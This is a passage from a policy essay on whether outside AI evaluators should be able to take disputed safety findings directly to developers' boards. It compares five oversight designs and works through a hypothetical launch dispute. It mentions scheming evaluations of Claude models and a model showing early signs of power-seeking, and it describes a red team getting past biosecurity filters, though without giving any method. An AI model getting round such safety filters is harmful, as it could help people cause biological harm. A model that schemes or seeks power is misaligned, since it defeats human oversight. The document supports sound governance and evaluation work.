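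The government testers weren't responsible for settling such a dispute either. The UK AI Security Institute says its work on safeguards is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and help developers make their systems more secure. When the US institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, NIST said it planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Such feedback can help a company fix a problem, but the company can still release the model without acting on it.

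Claude Opus 4 could have led to a real dispute. Suppose Apollo had tested the final version a week before the launch and got the results it published in June. It might have accepted the release, given the large improvement in the milder setting and its doubts about its earlier advice. If it had advised against deployment again, Anthropic's staff could not have answered that they were still training the model. Someone would have had to postpone the launch or overrule Apollo, and it would have mattered a great deal whether the directors and trustees heard Apollo's reasons. The real case doesn't show what would have happened, because nobody is known to have faced that choice.

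Companies that cooperate well with testers on repairs may still deny them access to the next model. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not give the British institute access to new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. In August, the US government completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it hadn't published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared the following month. The framework might contain a rule on who at a company must receive the testers' findings.

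Sometimes an evaluator can't reach a conclusion, so it has no fault to report. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its assessments, records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. This gave engineers no fault to fix, but someone at Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model without that assessment. The company released it that month.

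## Arguments for and against a direct line from evaluators to the board

A direct route to the board would matter most when an evaluator and the developer's staff have both studied a finding and still disagree about releasing the model. Several researchers have proposed that directors receive outsiders' conclusions in full. No developer is known to have given evaluators a standing right to bring their findings directly to the board.

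### The case for a direct route

Most directors work part-time and learn about the company from executives. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes this as a principal-agent problem. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but executives have the information and may tell directors what they think directors want to hear.

Executives also have commercial reasons to release models. By 2024 the leading developers had promised to pause if their safeguards fell short, but Schuett argues that a pause would cost so much that the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Commercial incentives can also favour caution. Alphabet, for example, lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But a management team can discount a small chance of a disaster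 two years later much more easily than a visible embarrassment like that one.

Management also usually decides whether to invite the evaluator back, and *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that paying her the same whatever she finds doesn't remove the pressure this creates. The paper was co-written by staff of METR and Apollo Research, who would benefit from stronger rights for evaluators.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have kept from upper management. A reviewer who can report only to those managers may have to choose between exposing the employees and dropping the matter.

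Even with a direct route to the board, management would still control evaluators' access, and using the route might make an evaluator's position worse. If she calls a director without telling her usual contact, the contact will probably remember it when the company chooses testers for the next model. This is a reason to prefer automatic routes. If every evaluator's report goes to the board committee, an evaluator can send one without accusing anyone.

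### Objections and replies

Many directors could not tell a sound study of a model's safeguards from a weak one. If they received an alarming report and a calm rebuttal, they might side with the staff they know, as the director in Nathan Labenz's story may have done, or block a harmless release to be safe. But directors already rely on staff briefings full of technical claims they can't check. From the evaluator's report, they at least learn that qualified people disagree. They can then ask what evidence would settle the question and who could collect it before the launch. They need somebody outside management to help them with that, or they will end up depending on the staff again.

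Evaluators may also see only part of the evidence, as Apollo did when it advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. The remedy is to give directors the company's reply along with the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a procedure that gives the company set opportunities to correct errors, supply missing evidence and answer preliminary conclusions. The auditors record its objections and how they dealt with them. Remaining disagreements go to arbitration or a similar process, without significantly delaying the rest of the audit. This works for an audit that takes months. If release is a week away, the company would need to reply within a day or two, because five days of checking facts would use up most of the time.

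A direct line might also lead evaluators to escalate every dispute. Schuett warns that boards can suffer from "assurance fatigue" when too many people report to them separately, and he recommends integrated reports where appropriate. These would save directors' time, but if management combines the reports, it may again reduce a dissenting report to one line.

The number of reports is probably manageable. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. If one developer kept to that pace and used six evaluators per release, its committee would receive about 20 reports a year, or 40 if it released models twice as often. Directors can't study 40 technical reports, so they would need a rule for deciding which evaluators to hear. An evaluator might qualify if she had advised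 against release or staff had withheld data she needed, and the company's written reply had not resolved the matter. Evaluators would also have a reason to use the right sparingly, because a committee that had looked into three false alarms would take a fourth warning less seriously.

Confidential details could spread as more people receive them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, or about 12 a year across all the companies studied. A report to a few directors with a legal duty of confidence is a smaller risk than an outsider with access to the company's systems. The directors' copy can omit the most dangerous details, such as the exact wording of an attack. For the rest, companies can use the measures Homewood and colleagues recommend for reviewers, including supervised reading rooms and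 logs of who opened which file. The evaluator's contract should also name the directors she may speak to, so that she doesn't have to guess whether a conversation would breach it.

The objection that may worry engineers most is that a direct line to the board could make staff less candid. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves, or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace, if reviewers examine their communications. Evaluators and engineers now solve many problems in weekly calls and shared chat channels, and they would solve fewer if an engineer's offhand remark could reach the board. Limiting the direct route to written reports and formal objections would protect most of these conversations, but directors would miss any warning that an evaluator never wrote down.

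### Who gets the report in the published proposals

Homewood and colleagues write about compliance reviews, in which an outside firm checks whether a developer is following its own safety policy. They expect the board and senior management to receive a detailed report, and suggest that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council could receive a similar one. They say that the company or the reviewer would provide the report, but don't specify which. This matters because evaluators have a direct line to the board only if they can send the report themselves.

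*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full report to the board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and the company could publish a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. The full report would contain the auditor's reservations and recommendations and state what the company had refused to show, so directors could see how much the auditor had been unable to check.

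Schuett proposes a permanent team inside the company, called internal audit, that checks whether the company's risk management works and reports to the board instead of to executives. The head of internal audit tells directors how far they can trust what the chief risk officer tells them about the size of the risks.

These proposals mainly concern planned reviews, where the parties can agree on the scope and recipients in advance. They are less useful to a tester who finds something alarming shortly before a launch. A compliance reviewer could even conclude that the company followed all its rules when it released the model the tester had objected to.

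### Five designs

No developer appears to have adopted any of the following designs for outside evaluators' findings, though some have arrangements that come close.

| Design | What goes in | Who decides | Nearest known practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of every outside report | The evaluator's unedited report and the company's reply | The committee | Anthropic must send its board and trust the internal feedback on its Risk Reports |
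| Private meeting without management | The evaluator's account and her answers to questions | The chair decides whom to invite, and the committee decides what to do | None known |
| Named director | A call or letter from an evaluator | The director decides whether to involve the committee | Anthropic's staff can take complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer to a director |
| Internal audit team | An audit of how staff handled outside findings | The head of audit proposes what to examine, and the board approves the plan and acts on the results | Microsoft's internal audit |
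| Technical adviser | The adviser's assessment, with the original report attached | The committee, on the adviser's recommendation | OpenAI's first safety committee consulted security experts whom the company retained |

Copying reports to directors takes almost no effort, but it fails if nobody reads them, which is a real danger when a 90-page document arrives among the papers for a two-hour meeting. It can also fail before the report arrives. Developers comment on drafts, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face report, so a final report that reaches directors "unedited" may already have been through several rounds of staff comments. The committee could also ask for the first complete draft and accept that it will contain some mistakes.

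In a private meeting with directors, an evaluator can say things she would hesitate to put in writing, and the directors can ask her how sure she is. The idea comes from ordinary companies, where the board's audit committee regularly meets the outside accountants without executives in the room. But such meetings follow a fixed schedule, so the next one may come after a launch that the evaluator is worried about. The evaluator may also be confident but wrong, with nobody present to correct her. If the chair relies on management to suggest whom to invite, the committee may never meet the evaluators with the most serious objections.

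Naming a director as the contact is the easiest design to publish, since it takes only a name and an address. It would have spared Labenz the search for an introduction, but the director could still have asked the staff whether to take him seriously. The design depends on one person, who may be travelling, have a conflict of interest or not be interested. Contacting a director is also a conspicuous step that most evaluators would avoid. A company could reduce these problems by naming two directors and requiring them to tell the whole committee whenever an evaluator contacts them. The design would be most useful to someone the other designs miss, such as a tester who has no finished report because the company ended her access.

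Internal audit has the most research behind it. Schuett suggests that an internal audit team could also serve as a trusted contact for whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer believes that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it threatens to fire the engineer. Internal audit could take the case to the board without sensitive information leaving the company. Schuett has employees in mind, but the same team could receive an evaluator's objection.

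An audit's more natural job would be to check whether the staff route to the board works. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of governance, which includes oversight and escalation. Governance audits are the cheapest and disrupt staff least. An auditor could compare each of the last ten outside reports with what the directors received, and ask staff about any differences. The interviews would be essential because written rules may not describe what people do. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits found that people systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

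Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent of them, and that few people know both auditing and advanced AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* says internal audit alone is too close to the company to give credible assurance. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists and can withhold the most sensitive material from them. Auditing also adds delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal audit might have added weeks or months.

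When Schuett revised his paper in 2024, none of the leading AI developers seemed to have an internal audit team. Microsoft, which trains its own models, now comes closest to his proposal. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) keeps the internal audit and board oversight from the 2025 version. Microsoft also has channels for outsiders to report concerns about a model, and its board has a committee whose charter covers responsible AI. But the framework doesn't connect the channels to the committee, so an outsider's report could stop with the staff who receive it.

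European rules may push other developers in this direction, though a company could probably comply without letting an evaluator address its directors. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign must make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management is adequate, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body, according to Gomez and colleagues. Companies can decide how to staff this work. ASIS's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* lists internal and external auditors among those with responsibilities only "if available".

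A technical adviser would work only for the committee and would tell the directors which disagreements deserve their time. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has no known staff of its own, could probably use one immediately. But if the adviser misjudges a report, the directors may never hear about it, which could also happen when reports go through the company's staff. The adviser would also need access to the model, or would have to ask the company's staff to run every test.

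Hiring the adviser would also be difficult, because the people qualified for the job often have friends or former colleagues at the companies they would be judging, or own shares in them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a waiting period before people move between a developer and its auditors, but acknowledges that a long one may be impractical in such a small field. At a minimum, the committee, not the chief executive, should set the adviser's pay and decide whether to dismiss him.

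Giving directors both copies of the reports and an adviser would work best. The adviser makes it less likely that the reports go unread, and the copies let a director check what the adviser left out.

### A disputed release with a week to go

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 8 March 2027. Its board has a safety committee of four part-time directors who can delay a launch. On 1 March an outside biosecurity team reports that it took nine hours to get past the filters that stop the model from helping with dangerous pathogens. Staff retrain the filters on the team's transcripts, and the attack stops working.

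The team's leader says the repair blocks her wording but not her method, and asks for two more weeks of testing. The head of safety replies that a real attacker would need hundreds of attempts and that the company would ban the account long before then. Either could be right.

| Date | Staff route | Copies to the committee | Committee's technical adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 1 March | Evaluator reports to her contact | Evaluator reports to her contact and the committee | Evaluator reports to her contact and the adviser |
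| Tue 2 March | Staff repair the filters, and she objects | Staff repair the filters, and she objects in writing to both | Adviser questions her and the head of safety separately |
| Wed 3 March | Head of safety decides that the repair is enough | One director reads her report and objection and alerts the chair | Adviser asks her for 20 new variants of the attack |
| Thu 4 March | Staff write "jailbreak found and fixed" in the launch briefing | Chair asks management for a reply by Friday | Staff run the variants while he watches, and 7 succeed |
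| Fri 5 March | Chief executive approves the release and briefs the directors | Management replies that monitoring covers the remaining risk | Adviser and head of safety each send the committee one page |
| Sat 6 March | Nobody raises the matter again | Committee meets by phone with two conflicting accounts | Committee postpones the launch by a week |
| Mon 8 March | Company launches the model | Company launches unless the committee has voted to delay | Staff work on the filters |

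Under the staff route, the head of safety settles the dispute on Wednesday. The chief executive, who may not know about the dispute, approves the launch on Friday. Nobody has lied to him or to the directors, since the staff did find a jailbreak and fix it.

If the directors receive copies of the report, they can learn about the disagreement and make the decision themselves. But they have two opinions and no new evidence, so they might postpone the launch to gather more, or trust the head of safety, whom they have known for years. If none of them opens the report before the weekend, the launch goes ahead as it would have under the staff route.

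The adviser gets both sides to run a test that could prove one of them wrong. The 7 successes out of 20 show that the repair was too narrow, but the head of safety could still be right about monitoring, because an attacker might lose the account before getting anything useful. The committee has to weigh that uncertainty against the drawbacks of a week's delay, and the chief executive can argue for launching on time. If all 20 variants had failed, the adviser could have recommended releasing the model on Monday, and the evaluator would have had a much weaker case for delay.

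An internal audit could not have settled this dispute in time. Gomez and colleagues say even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, so one that began on 1 March would end between 12 and 26 April. Microsoft's *Internal Audit*, a promotional document, gives a median of two weeks for issuing an audit report, down from three. An external review on Anthropic's 30-day timetable would also miss the launch. The directors could still use any of these reviews afterwards to learn whether the staff had treated the objection fairly.

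Copies and an adviser help only if the directors act before the launch. Homewood and colleagues suggest that, before a compliance review, a company could decide which actions it will delay if the reviewer finds it has broken its own policy. Even their most comprehensive approach would delay only certain actions, and only for failures in key areas. They also expect companies to resist reviews that could delay a release.

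A committee could adapt this idea by letting an evaluator's written objection hold a launch for up to five working days, unless the directors lift the hold sooner. Evaluators could then delay a release but not veto it. In the example, the objection on Tuesday 2 March would hold the model until Tuesday 9 March at the latest, one day after the planned launch. An objection the evening before a launch could delay it by a full week, which would give the company a reason to let evaluators have the model earlier.
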